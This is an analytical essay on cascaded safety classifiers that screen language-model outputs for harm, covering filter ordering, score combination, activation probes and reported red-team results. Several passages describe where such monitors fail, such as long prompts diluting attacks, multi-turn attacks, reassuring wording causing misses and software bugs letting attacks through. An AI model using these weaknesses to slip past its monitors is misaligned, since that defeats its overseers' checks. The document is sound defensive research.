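A low computing bill doesn't show that a first stage is good, because errors can also lower the bill. Reller (1987), in *Reliability Diagnostic Strategies for Series Systems Under Imperfect Testing*, studied engineers who test the parts of a broken machine one by one and stop when a test points to a fault. Mistaken readings that end the search early reduce the expected cost of testing, so her model adds a penalty for the wasted repair. In a cascade with pass exits, each first-stage miss also saves a second check, and a filter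 that released everything would have the lowest computing bill.

### Which filter to run first

The order of yes-or-no filters with pass exits affects only how much computing the system uses. For filters with independent results, the cheapest order runs them by

cost ÷ probability of exit,

starting with the lowest ratio. The ratio is the average amount a developer pays for each output that the filter removes from the queue.

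To see why, compare two neighbouring filters, A and B. Running A first costs A's price, plus B's price for the share of outputs that A doesn't release. Running B first costs B's price, plus A's price for the share that B doesn't release. A should go first if

A's probability of exit × B's cost > B's probability of exit × A's cost,

which is the same as A having the lower ratio. The swap doesn't affect the filters before or after the pair, because the same outputs reach them either way. Any sequence that breaks the rule therefore has a neighbouring pair that can be swapped to save money.

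The following three filters illustrate the rule.

| Filter | Cost per output | Share released | Cost ÷ share released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| Small classifier | 4 | 80% | 5 |
| Large model | 20 | 95% | 21 |

The small classifier should go first, although it costs four times as much as the word list. If the word list runs second and the large model last, the average cost per output is 4 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 20 = 7.8. Swapping the first two filters raises it to 8.2. Running the large model before the small classifier raises it much more, to 19.2 if the word list goes first and 20.2 if the large model does.

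The rule comes from factory inspection. According to Grieshop's *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model* (1972), Price posed the problem in 1959 for products that go through a series of tests and are removed from the line at the first failure. Price proposed calculating the cost of every possible test order. Mitten then proved that ranking the tests by cost divided by probability of rejection gives the lowest-cost order without those calculations.

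Later writers often credit the rule to someone other than Mitten. In the review *Sequential testing problem*, Ünlüyurt (2025) attributes it to a 1972 paper by Butterworth, but Grieshop's thesis, dated January 1972, already quotes Mitten's procedure in full. Reller found the same ratio in several later models of fault-finding. In *The Least Cost Testing Sequence Problem*, Sampath Kumar, Sarma and Sekhar treat the problem as a special case of a workshop scheduling rule that ranks jobs by the time they take relative to their importance.

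An early exit rejects the item in factory inspection but releases the output in a pass-exit cascade. The same arithmetic applies to both, and to a sequence of block exits if the developer uses each filter's probability of blocking. When harm is rare, that probability is tiny, so the ratio of computing to probability is very large. A word list that uses 1 unit of computing per output and blocks 1 output in 10,000 uses 10,000 units for each output it blocks, which also shows why block exits save so little computing.

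The rule can fail when filters are correlated. If the small classifier would release every output that the word list releases, the word list has nothing left to release when it runs second. The recommended order then costs 8.2, and dropping the word list would lower the cost to 8.0 without changing any decisions. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the cheapest order is NP-complete when filters can depend on one another in any way, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. One method always finds an order that costs at most four times the minimum.

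Few developers will need the rule, because three filters have only six possible orders, and a developer can calculate the cost of each from a sample of outputs that all three have scored. A more serious limitation is that the rule treats the thresholds as fixed, although they determine the exit probabilities in a real cascade. Ünlüyurt describes research on scanning shipping containers at ports in which the designers also adjust the sensors' thresholds and count the cost of wrong classifications. Viola and Jones considered optimizing the number of stages, their features and their thresholds together, but judged this "a tremendously difficult problem". They instead set a target hit rate and false-alarm rate for each stage, and added features until the stage met both.

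Ünlüyurt also remarks that few studies apply this theory to real data. Such studies would show how much money the ordering rule saves when costs and exit rates are only estimates, though the rule is a mathematical result and its correctness doesn't depend on them.

### Keeping the first score

In the cascades above, the second stage decides by itself once it receives an output, however suspicious the first stage found it.

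The alternative is to combine the evidence from the two scores. If the scores are independent among harmful outputs and also among harmless ones, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms of the ratios add. A positive logarithm is evidence of harm, and a negative one is evidence against it. For the invented service, β is about 10, so blocking is the better choice when the sum exceeds ln 10, or about 2.3.

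Suppose the service's first filter gives an output a score of 3.5. With d′ = 2, this score is 148 times as likely for a harmful output as for a harmless one. Immediate blocking requires a ratio of 198, so the filter sends the output to the second stage. The second stage gives it a score that is only three times as likely for a harmful output, which is weak evidence. If the second stage's scores also follow normal curves of equal width, its hit rate of 95% and false-alarm rate of 0.1% imply a d′ of 4.7 and a threshold at a likelihood ratio of about 31.

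The second stage releases the output if it uses only its own score. Together, the two scores give a likelihood ratio of 148 × 3, or about 445, and the output has about a 4% chance of being harmful. The service should block it, because the average loss is 43 units from releasing it and about 1 from blocking it.

Keeping the first stage's score can also prevent false alarms. If the first stage gives a likelihood ratio of 0.2, just enough to escalate, and the second gives 40, the service would block the output based on the second stage alone. But the combined ratio is 0.2 × 40 = 8, so the service should release the output.

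The next table compares the total cost per 10,000 outputs for three versions of the pass-exit cascade, all with the same first-stage threshold.

| How the second stage decides | Misses | Second checks | Final false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By its own score, original threshold | 68 | 53 | 5 | 126 |
| By its own score, threshold reset | 41 | 53 | 17 | 111 |
| By the sum of both scores | 34 | 53 | 12 | 99 |

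Resetting the second threshold produces more than half of the total saving. The original threshold was too strict for this service, partly because it did not account for the first stage's filtering. An escalated output is nearly twice as likely to be harmful as an average one, so the second stage should flag it at a likelihood ratio of 5.4 instead of 31. Adding the scores saves a further 12 units and requires almost no extra computing.

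### Wald's two bounds

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test adds the log likelihood ratio of each new observation to a running total. It stops with one verdict when the total reaches an upper bound, and with the other when it reaches a lower bound. With *m* for the tolerated miss rate and *a* for the tolerated false-alarm rate, the bounds are

upper bound = ln [(1 − *m*) ÷ *a*]

lower bound = ln [*m* ÷ (1 − *a*)].

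The upper bound sets a minimum likelihood ratio for blocking an output, so the test must block harmful outputs at least that many times as often as harmless ones. The test blocks a share 1 − *m* of harmful outputs and a share *a* of harmless ones, so this minimum can't be higher than (1 − *m*) ÷ *a*. The same reasoning about released outputs gives the lower bound. The formulas are slightly cautious because the total usually overshoots a bound. As a result, the sum of the two error rates doesn't exceed the sum of the tolerated rates.

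If a developer tolerates misses on 5% of harmful outputs and false alarms on 0.1% of harmless ones, the bounds are 6.9 and −3.0. In the example above, the first stage contributes 5.0, so the test continues because the total is between the bounds. The second stage adds 1.1, for a total of 6.1, still below the upper bound.

Wald's test would now require another observation, but a two-stage cascade has none left. Luan and colleagues describe a version for a limited number of cues, which compares the final total with the cut-off based on costs. The total of 6.1 is far above the invented service's cut-off of 2.3, so the service blocks the output. Deciding this way means the system's error rates may differ from the tolerated ones, because Wald's guarantee holds only if the test can continue until it reaches a bound.

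Wald's bounds also leave out the base rate and the costs of the errors. They suit a developer who works with error budgets, in the spirit of Neyman and Pearson. A developer who can state the costs can derive the bounds from them, as with the escalation and blocking limits β₁ and β₂. For the invented service, these limits were 0.12 and 198, or −2.2 and 5.3 as logarithms. With them, screening stops sooner in both directions than it would with Wald's bounds.

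The best bounds are harder to calculate. Luan and colleagues note that they depend on each cue's sensitivity and cost and on the order of the cues. The escalation limits for the invented service would therefore shift slightly if the second stage kept the first score, because β₁ and β₂ are calculated as if it doesn't.

Keeping scores also weakens the case for a fixed order of filters. Reller reports Butler and Lieberman's argument that the order can be set in advance when tests give perfect yes-or-no answers, because anything that reaches a given point in the sequence must have had the same earlier results. With scores, outputs reach the second stage with different amounts of evidence, so the system could send the most suspicious ones directly to the best classifier and the rest to one that uses less compute.

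### What adding scores requires

Adding log likelihood ratios works only if the scores behind them are calibrated. If a probe is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, a score of 0.99 should mean a likelihood ratio of 99. But if only nine out of ten outputs with that score are harmful in a balanced test set, the true ratio is 9. Using the raw score would then overstate the evidence by ln 11, or 2.4, which is more than the total evidence the invented service needs to block an output.

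Calibration is hardest for extreme scores, where it matters most. Only about 1 in 4,300 harmless outputs would score 3.5 or higher on the service's cheap filter, so a test set of 10,000 would contain two or three, too few to estimate a likelihood ratio. A developer can collect a million harmless outputs fairly easily, but harmful ones are scarce and attackers keep changing them.

The developer also has to know how strongly the scores are correlated within each group, that is, among harmless outputs and among harmful ones. If both filters react to the same chemical vocabulary, adding their scores counts that vocabulary twice. Luan and colleagues model correlated cues as normal curves with the same correlation *r* in both groups. Under that assumption, the right total is a weighted sum of the two scores, each measured from the midpoint between its harmless and harmful averages. With d₁ and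 d₂ for the filters' sensitivities, the weights are

(d₁ − *r* × d₂) ÷ (1 − *r*²) for the first score

(d₂ − *r* × d₁) ÷ (1 − *r*²) for the second.

Without correlation, the weights are d₁ and d₂, which are 2 and 4.7 in the invented service. With a correlation of 0.3, the weight on the first score falls to 0.6, and the combined likelihood ratio in the worked example falls from 445 to 14, barely enough to block. With a correlation of 0.4, the ratio falls to 4, and the service should release the output. At about 0.42, the first score adds no information beyond the second, and above that its weight becomes negative. A developer who assumed independence would count the shared evidence twice and block outputs that the service should release.

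Estimating *r* from escalated outputs alone is misleading, because the first stage has already removed the low scores. Fitting the weights directly is more practical. Logistic regression on examples that have both scores finds weights that allow for the correlation and correct simple calibration errors. It can use escalated examples alone, because the weighted sum will apply only to escalated outputs. Anthropic's cascade uses fixed weights of this kind. Two weights and a constant need far fewer examples than the fuller models that Luan and colleagues tested, but the weights can still become outdated when the traffic changes.

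Some second stages return only a verdict and no score, like the language model in the cascades that Kramár and colleagues tested. The verdict still has a likelihood ratio. If the second stage has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 950 and a pass multiplies them by 0.05. To justify blocking an output that the second stage has passed, the first stage's score would need a likelihood ratio of about 200. That is almost exactly the level at which the first stage should have blocked the output without running the second stage. Keeping the first score is then no better than letting the first stage block outputs directly, which saved the invented service about 1 unit. The developer would gain more by having the second stage output a confidence score.

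## What the cheap stage reads: words, topics and the model's own activations

The invented service's cheap filter has a d′ of 2 regardless of what it reads. A real filter can read a text's words, its topic, or the guarded model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while writing the text. This choice affects how much computing the filter needs, how sensitive it is and which outputs it gets wrong.

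### Words, topics and small classifiers

A word list searches the raw text for fixed strings or patterns, such as the name of a toxin. It needs almost no computing, and a developer can see why it flagged something. But it can't distinguish an instruction from a warning, so it raises false alarms on safety leaflets. It also misses dangerous procedures that avoid the listed words.

Filters that read more than words can also depend too heavily on a single word. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested a probe on a question from someone who had gone through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery. The probe classified the question as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

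A topic classifier determines only whether a text is about a given subject. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI used one for GPT-5 that checked whether content was related to biology. Such a filter flags harmless biology by design, so its false-alarm rate is at least the share of harmless outputs that are about biology. Its misses are mostly harmful texts it doesn't recognise as being about the topic.

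A topic classifier can still make a good first stage. Suppose all the harmful outputs in the invented service are about biology, as are 3% of the harmless ones, and the classifier flags 98% of the harmful outputs and all the harmless ones about biology. With the same second stage as before, the cascade would cost between 72 and 82 units per 10,000 outputs, depending on how many of the second stage's false alarms are about biology. With the d′ = 2 filter, the cost was 126. A topic classifier would be little use against harassment, which can occur in a conversation about anything.

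A small text classifier learns from labelled examples which combinations of words are associated with harm. It can separate a recipe from a warning better than a word list can, but it also learns any shortcut in the examples. McKenzie and colleagues ran into this problem when OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote their training examples, because the first ones relied too much on particular words. They then had GPT-4o invent situations before writing the users' messages, and they removed examples that a classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial". Some of the problem remained, and phrases like "minor wound" sometimes led the probe to misclassify high-stakes messages. A filter with this flaw can miss harmful texts that use reassuring language.

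### A weighted sum of activations

A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and every layer produces a list of several thousand activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation *x* by a weight *w* and adds the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + constant

probability of harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)).

A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until the probabilities fit the labelled examples as closely as possible. The probabilities apply to the mix of harmful and harmless texts in the training data, so they need correcting for the base rate in real traffic.

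A single-layer probe uses the activations of one layer, and the developer has to find a good one. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B by cross-validation, while Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of Gemini. The choice makes a modest difference. When Oldfield and colleagues tried six layers of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe's F1 score, which combines precision and the hit rate into one number, ranged from about 83% to 85%.

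An all-layer probe joins the activations from every layer into one long list and gives each its own weight. In Anthropic's tests, this probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, and every version with fewer layers let through more.

Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open model Gemma 3 27B to illustrate how much computation a probe needs. They describe the model as having 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, so a probe that reads every layer has about 188,000 weights. For each token, the probe does one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 377,000 operations in total. A separate language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token. The table applies the same arithmetic to a single-layer probe and to a text classifier with 100 million parameters.

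| Filter | Operations per token |
|---|---|
| Probe on one layer | about 8,000 |
| Probe on all 46 layers | about 377,000 |
| Text classifier with 100 million parameters | about 200 million |
| Language model with 4 billion parameters | about 8 billion |

Oldfield and colleagues used the same model and report 5,376 activations per layer. That would raise the all-layer figure to about 495,000, still about 16,000 times smaller than the figure for the 4-billion-parameter classifier.

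These figures count only the weighted sum, because the guarded model computes the activations anyway. The second stage therefore accounts for nearly all of the computing that Anthropic's system adds, which Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts at about 1%. A company that uses someone else's model over the internet usually can't see the activations, so it would have to run its own model to get them. A probe also works only with the model it was trained on, so each new model needs a new probe.

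Activations also carry context without extra computation, because the model already computes them from everything that comes before a token, including the user's question. Some answers look harmless until you read the question, which is why Anthropic replaced a text classifier that processed only the answer with one that processes both.

### Checking at every token

Because a harmless answer has to pass every check as it streams, a filter that scores it after each token has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check of a harmless output has a probability *a* of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the probability that none of *T* checks raises one is (1 − *a*)ᵀ. Therefore

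probability of at least one false alarm = 1 − (1 − *a*)ᵀ.

With *a* = 0.1% and 1,000 tokens, the filter would stop 63% of harmless outputs. To stop only 0.1% of them, it would need a false-alarm rate of about one in a million per check.

Real checks are strongly correlated, because neighbouring tokens share almost all of their context and a chemistry lesson is about chemistry throughout. False alarms therefore cluster in a few outputs. If the checks were perfectly correlated, 1,000 of them would falsely flag no more outputs than one check, so the actual false alarm rate per output in this example lies between 0.1% and 63%.

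Results from Google DeepMind suggest roughly where real probes fall in this range. One of its linear probes, which used the highest moving average of the token scores, flagged 1.0% of ordinary short prompts and 13.6% of long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. If the checks had been independent, the rate on long prompts would have been about 60%, even assuming the short prompts were as long as 10,000 tokens.

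A developer can avoid estimating the correlation by choosing the threshold from the highest score in each harmless output, rather than from the scores of single tokens. Limiting the share of conversations refused, as Anthropic did with a 0.1% limit on WildChat, has the same effect. But the threshold then suits only outputs about as long as those in the sample.

Repeated checks also raise the hit rate, since a long harmful passage gives the filter many chances to catch it.

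### Averaging over 16 tokens

In one of two changes to the usual way of training a probe, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single token with an extremely high score could not cause a whole text to be flagged.

If the random variation in the 16 scores were independent, averaging would cut its standard deviation to a quarter and raise d′ fourfold. With a correlation of *r* between every pair of scores, averaging over *M* tokens multiplies d′ by

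√[*M* ÷ (1 + (*M* − 1) × *r*)].

For 16 tokens and a correlation of 0.5, this is only 1.37. Correlation thus limits both the false alarms from repeated checks and the benefit of averaging.

A longer window also dilutes a short harmful passage with the harmless text around it. Anthropic's probe let through the fewest attacks with a window of about 16 tokens, and did worse with much shorter or longer ones. Once trained, the probe uses an exponential moving average instead of a window. Older scores gradually lose weight in this average, and the probe stores only one number between tokens rather than the last 16 scores.

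### Putting the weight on the most suspicious tokens

The second change concerned the labels, which describe whole conversations, while the probe scores them token by token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless question about toxins, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training raises the score throughout that conversation and lowers it throughout the other, which pushes the probability for the shared opening towards 50%.

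Anthropic's method measures the error at each token but gives more weight to tokens with high scores. With *s* for the averaged score at a token, the weight is

e^*s* ÷ (sum of e^*s* over all tokens in the conversation).

If a conversation had three tokens, with scores of −3, 0 and 3, their weights would be 0.2%, 4.7% and 95%. In a harmful conversation, the probe can give the opening a low score with almost no penalty, as long as it gives a high score later. In a harmless conversation, nearly all the weight falls on the token that came closest to a false alarm. This matches how the filter is used, since a single flag ends the answer.

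Cunningham and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together. They used about 7,000 conversations in which testers tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe with neither change let through the most attacks. Each change helped by itself, and the two together worked best. Two other training methods based on the highest score so far did worse than the combination. The test conversations were cut off at 20,000 tokens, so the results don't show how the probe would do on longer ones.

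### Probes for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as a request for medical advice. These conversations are not necessarily harmful. The team trained the probes on examples written by GPT-4o and tested them on six existing data sets, including medical notes, mental-health posts and requests to use software tools.

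They compared six ways of combining the token scores. The best were a plain average and two weighted averages. One of the weighted averages, the attention probe, learns how much each token should count. Using only the last token consistently performed poorly.

The probes' average area under the ROC curve was above 0.91, close to the 0.92 that corresponds to d′ = 2. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, these figures imply a d′ of about 2.1 for the probe and 2.5 for the language model, which needed about a million times as much computing. The invented service's filter is therefore fairly realistic. The tests may overstate the accuracy of both methods, however, because GPT-4o labelled the training and test data and the researchers discarded the cases it rated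 ambiguous.

They conclude that neither method is accurate enough to act on users directly, but that probes can work as a first filter with a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40%.

The cascade ranks conversations by the probe's score, sends the ones closest to the median to a language model, and averages the two scores. This combination did better than the probe or the language model alone, except when it used the strongest language model. One model with 8 billion parameters did as well when it checked only the 40% of cases where the probe was least certain as when it checked every case.

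This way of choosing cases works only because half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell between the two groups. In the invented service, the median output is harmless. Sending the middle 10% of outputs to the second stage would escalate 10% of the harmless outputs and only 1.4% of the harmful ones.

In the same study, adding just 32 labelled examples from the kind of traffic the probe would screen made it more accurate, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted language model. The synthetic examples still helped when 256 real ones were available.

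### Very long prompts

Google DeepMind's probes were designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes on 3,175 prompts, none of which were long, and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. They made the long prompts by surrounding short requests with large amounts of code.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
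|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 55.4% |
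| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The linear probe that averages all tokens missed almost every attack in long prompts, because a 100-token request is only 1/9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt. Assuming normal curves of equal width, its d′ fell from 3.4 on short prompts to 0.2 on long ones, which is too low for any threshold to make the filter useful.

The highest moving average has a different problem. Its d′ fell only slightly, from about 3.5 to 3.2, but its bias *c* went from 0.6 to −0.5. The threshold was conservative for short prompts but became liberal for long ones, because a longer prompt has more chances to produce a high score. A separate threshold for long prompts might correct much of this shift in bias.

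The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens, then uses the highest average. It worked almost equally well on short and long prompts, although its training data included no long ones. Training an attention probe on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

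Attacks that built up over several turns of a conversation remained difficult to detect. The selected probe missed 26% of them, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 63% for the linear probe that averages all tokens. Only 41 training examples were of this kind. No classifier was best on every type of data.

Google DeepMind chose thresholds using a weighted error rate, which was 2.6% for the selected probe, 2.0% for the language model Flash and 6.2% for the averaging linear probe. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. Sending more than the best share to Flash raised the error rate, because the probe was right about some prompts that Flash got wrong. The evidence for the cascade's advantage is not strong, because the error bars are wide and the researchers plotted many thresholds on the test data.

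### Adding terms when the score is unclear

A linear probe considers each activation separately, so it can't learn that two activations suggest harm only when both are high. The polynomial probes of Oldfield and colleagues can, because they also multiply activations together. The second-degree term is

sum of *w*ᵢⱼ × *x*ᵢ × *x*ⱼ over all pairs of activations.

The third-degree term uses groups of three, and so on up to groups of five. For Gemma 3 27B, the second-degree term alone would need about 29 million weights. Oldfield and colleagues instead calculate 64 weighted sums for each degree, raise each sum to the power of that degree and take a weighted sum of the results. The full fifth-degree probe then has about 1.4 million weights, compared with about 5,400 for the linear one.

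Training the probe's terms one at a time, while keeping the earlier ones fixed, gives a usable score after each term. This makes the early exits described above possible. Versions of the probe with fewer terms were unreliable when all the terms were trained together.

They trained the probes on about 87,000 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public collection of harmful and harmless texts, and tested them on 1,700 others. Across four language models, the full polynomial's F1 score was between 0.04 and 1.35 percentage points higher than the linear probe's. The gains were larger for some kinds of harm. Accuracy was almost 10 points higher on requests for private information and on social stereotypes. With early exits, the probe often did about as well as the full polynomial while using slightly more weights per prompt than a linear probe.

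The early exits save very little computation in absolute terms. The full polynomial runs once per prompt, on the average of the activations, and needs a few million operations. A language model with 4 billion parameters uses more than a thousand times as many on a single token. A developer who finds the polynomial more accurate could run all of it on every prompt.

### Unfamiliar data

The same study shows how much a probe's results depend on the test data. F1 scores were 95% to 98% on prompts held back from the training collection, but only 83% to 89% on the benchmark's separate test set.

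Oldfield and colleagues then tested the probes on three other collections, without retraining them or changing the threshold. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so it can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. The linear probe caught 99% of its 200 prompts and the polynomial probe all of them. The table shows the results for the other two collections.

| Test data | Probe | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Implied d′ |
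|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Linear | 78.7% | 12.5% | 1.9 |
| ToxicChat | Polynomial | 82.2% | 8.0% | 2.3 |
| OpenAI-Moderation | Linear | 85.4% | 32.6% | 1.5 |
| OpenAI-Moderation | Polynomial | 90.0% | 32.0% | 1.8 |

They attribute the false alarms mainly to differences in how the datasets define harm. For example, the probes flagged a request for a love story in which the girl dies, which ToxicChat labels harmless. A probe learns the labelling rules of its training data along with any general idea of harm, so some of these errors are disagreements about what counts as harmful.

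The polynomial probe was more sensitive on both ToxicChat and OpenAI-Moderation, but at these thresholds either probe would be suitable only as a first stage that escalates flagged outputs to a later one.

### Small language models

A small language model can read the question and answer together and apply written instructions, so it is the most flexible of the first-stage filters, but it also uses the most compute. Before Anthropic used probes, it built a cascade whose first stage was a language model about a third the size of the second. The first stage escalated about 10% of traffic and used about 77% of the system's compute, because it had to read all the traffic.

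The extra computing doesn't always lead to better decisions. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, probes did better than fine-tuned models with 1 billion parameters and about as well as models with 8 to 12 billion. Anthropic's probe let through fewer attacks than the small first-stage model it could replace. On WildGuardMix, the linear probe had an F1 score of 87%, compared with 77% for Llama Guard 3 8B and 70% for ShieldGemma 2B, two language models built to detect harmful content. This comparison favours the probe because only the probe was trained on examples from that dataset.

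Language models are also weak on long texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the smallest language model Google DeepMind tested, did about as well as the probes on short attacks but missed more than half of the long ones.

A developer can also reuse most of the guarded model's computation and retrain only its final layer as a classifier. In earlier work at Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that this outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the guarded model's size (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). They also found that linear probes matched a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size, with almost no added computation.

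A probe may also suit a cascade better than a small language model when the system adds the two stages' scores, because its mistakes differ more from those of the second stage. When the second stage decides alone, different mistakes lead to more misses, as described earlier. On attempted attacks, Anthropic's probe and its larger text classifier ranked conversations less similarly than two text classifiers did. The measurement covers only attacks, so it doesn't show whether the two filters raise false alarms on the same harmless outputs.

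## What two-stage screening systems have achieved

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published error figures for two-stage filters that guard their own models. Anthropic also reports how much computation its cascade uses and compares the cascade with earlier, simpler designs. All these results are self-reported. Researchers at Texas State University have tested cascades independently, but on routine business decisions and customer requests rather than harmful text.

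### Four systems at Anthropic

Anthropic's first published system (Sharma et al., 2025) had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the answer. Either could stop the exchange, so in effect both had block exits.

Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the earlier system as a baseline and compared it with three successors. All four systems screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To measure robustness, Anthropic paid red-teamers (testers who try to break a system) up to $35,000 for successful attacks. In the table, an attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of eight test questions.

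| System | Design | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 red-team queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads prompt and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
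| Production grade | Linear probe, then a language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

A classifier that read the prompt and answer together roughly halved both refusals and the rate of serious weaknesses, but it used 50% more compute. The two-stage cascade then made this classifier practical by cutting compute by more than four-fifths, with almost no change in refusals or serious weaknesses.

The production-grade system is the cheapest to run, but it refuses 50 queries in every 100,000, compared with 36 for the two-stage cascade. The probe may be responsible, because it flags harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifier does and has more than half the weight in the final decision. The two systems also guarded different models, so their traffic may have differed. For every 10,000 outputs in the invented service, the extra false alarms would cost 1.4 units, while replacing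 the small model with a probe would save about 38 units, at 0.01 units per second-stage check.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the production-grade system's refusal rate of 0.050% with the original 2025 system's 0.38%, a fall of 87%. The fall is about a third when compared with their own version of the original system, which refused 0.073%. The production-grade figure also comes from a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it. The refusal rates of all four systems include correct refusals, so their false-alarm rates are somewhat lower.

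### How Anthropic set the thresholds

For the two-stage cascade, Anthropic set the first threshold so that the small model flagged "the vast majority" of examples in its internal red-team data. It set the second threshold so that the larger classifier, working alone, would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

Calibrating the second stage as if it worked alone leaves the cascade below its false-alarm limit. A pass exit can only remove flags, so the cascade flags at most 0.1% of WildChat and probably less. Anthropic could have caught more attacks by lowering the second threshold until the cascade reached that limit. In the invented service, resetting the second threshold to suit the cascade cut the total cost from 126 units to 111.

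Any limit on false alarms, including the 0.1% limit, implies how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. With the invented service's second stage, the 0.1% limit is best if 1 output in 10,000 is harmful and a miss is about 320 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1 in a million is harmful, a miss would have to be about 32,000 times as bad. Cunningham and colleagues give no base rate for weapons-related outputs, so outsiders can't work out the ratio their limit implies.

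Using red-team examples to set the first threshold has a different weakness, because a filter that catches most of the attacks Anthropic has already collected may catch a smaller share of new ones.

### How strong the robustness evidence is

The rates of serious weaknesses are based on small counts. Red-teamers found 13 in about 695,000 queries to the last-generation system, 2 in 226,000 to the exchange classifier, 5 in 569,000 to the two-stage cascade and 1 in 198,000 to the production-grade system.

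If the production-grade system were no more robust than the last-generation one, testers would find 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 queries, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for greater robustness is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries. If all four systems were equally robust, a difference this large in favour of the newer ones would occur about one time in 20. There are too few data to rank the newer systems against each other. These calculations assume that testers find each weakness independently, although one discovery may lead to another.

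Starting with its test of the two-stage cascade, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, showed testers sample questions with marking schemes, and changed the rewards to favour attacks that worked on more questions. These changes probably helped the testers, in which case the figures understate the improvement. The query counts include only testers whose queries the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, so the counts depend partly on the filter being tested.

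An attack that works on all eight questions is more worrying than one that works on six. Testers found four such attacks on the last-generation system, after 27 hours of work on average, and one on the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none on the two newer systems, and the only serious weakness in the production-grade system took 30 hours to find. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal attacks on the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. So a low count in a bounty programme doesn't rule out success by better-equipped attackers.

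Government testers in Britain and the United States and the research group FAR.AI also attacked versions of these systems, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report these results separately. They also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through regardless of the classifier's accuracy.

### Do the reported costs add up?

In Anthropic's two-stage cascade, the first model costs about a third as much as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. If the second model costs 1 unit per exchange, the cost formula for two stages gives

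1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units.

The first stage accounts for 77% of this, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. The match is weak confirmation, because they may have calculated their figure the same way.

For the production-grade system, the probe uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives 0.055 units. This is 7.9 times lower than 0.433, which matches the reported reduction of about eight times. This system is also a better test of the formula, because the reported figures of 27.8 and 3.5 give the same ratio.

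The formula and the reported figures give different compute savings for each cascade compared with running its second stage alone. Cunningham and colleagues say that the updated second-stage classifier alone would use a third as much compute as the exchange classifier, which is 50 on the table's scale.

| Comparison | Saving from the formula | Saving from reported costs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage cascade instead of the second stage alone | 2.3 times | 1.8 times |
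| Production-grade system instead of the second stage alone | 18 times | 14 times |
| Production-grade system instead of the two-stage cascade | 7.9 times | 7.9 times |

Both cascades cost about 28% more than the formula predicts from a second-stage cost of 50. Each would fit the formula if the second stage alone cost about 64. The simplest explanation is that "a third" is approximate. A saving of 2.5 times would also round to three and would put the second stage at 60, which closes most of the gap.

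Longer escalated exchanges could also contribute to the gap. If they were 28% longer than average, they would explain all of it for the production-grade system but only about a quarter of it for the two-stage cascade, because most of the cascade's computing goes on traffic it never escalates. A classifier that joins partway through an answer also has to read the conversation from the start, which adds work in the same way.

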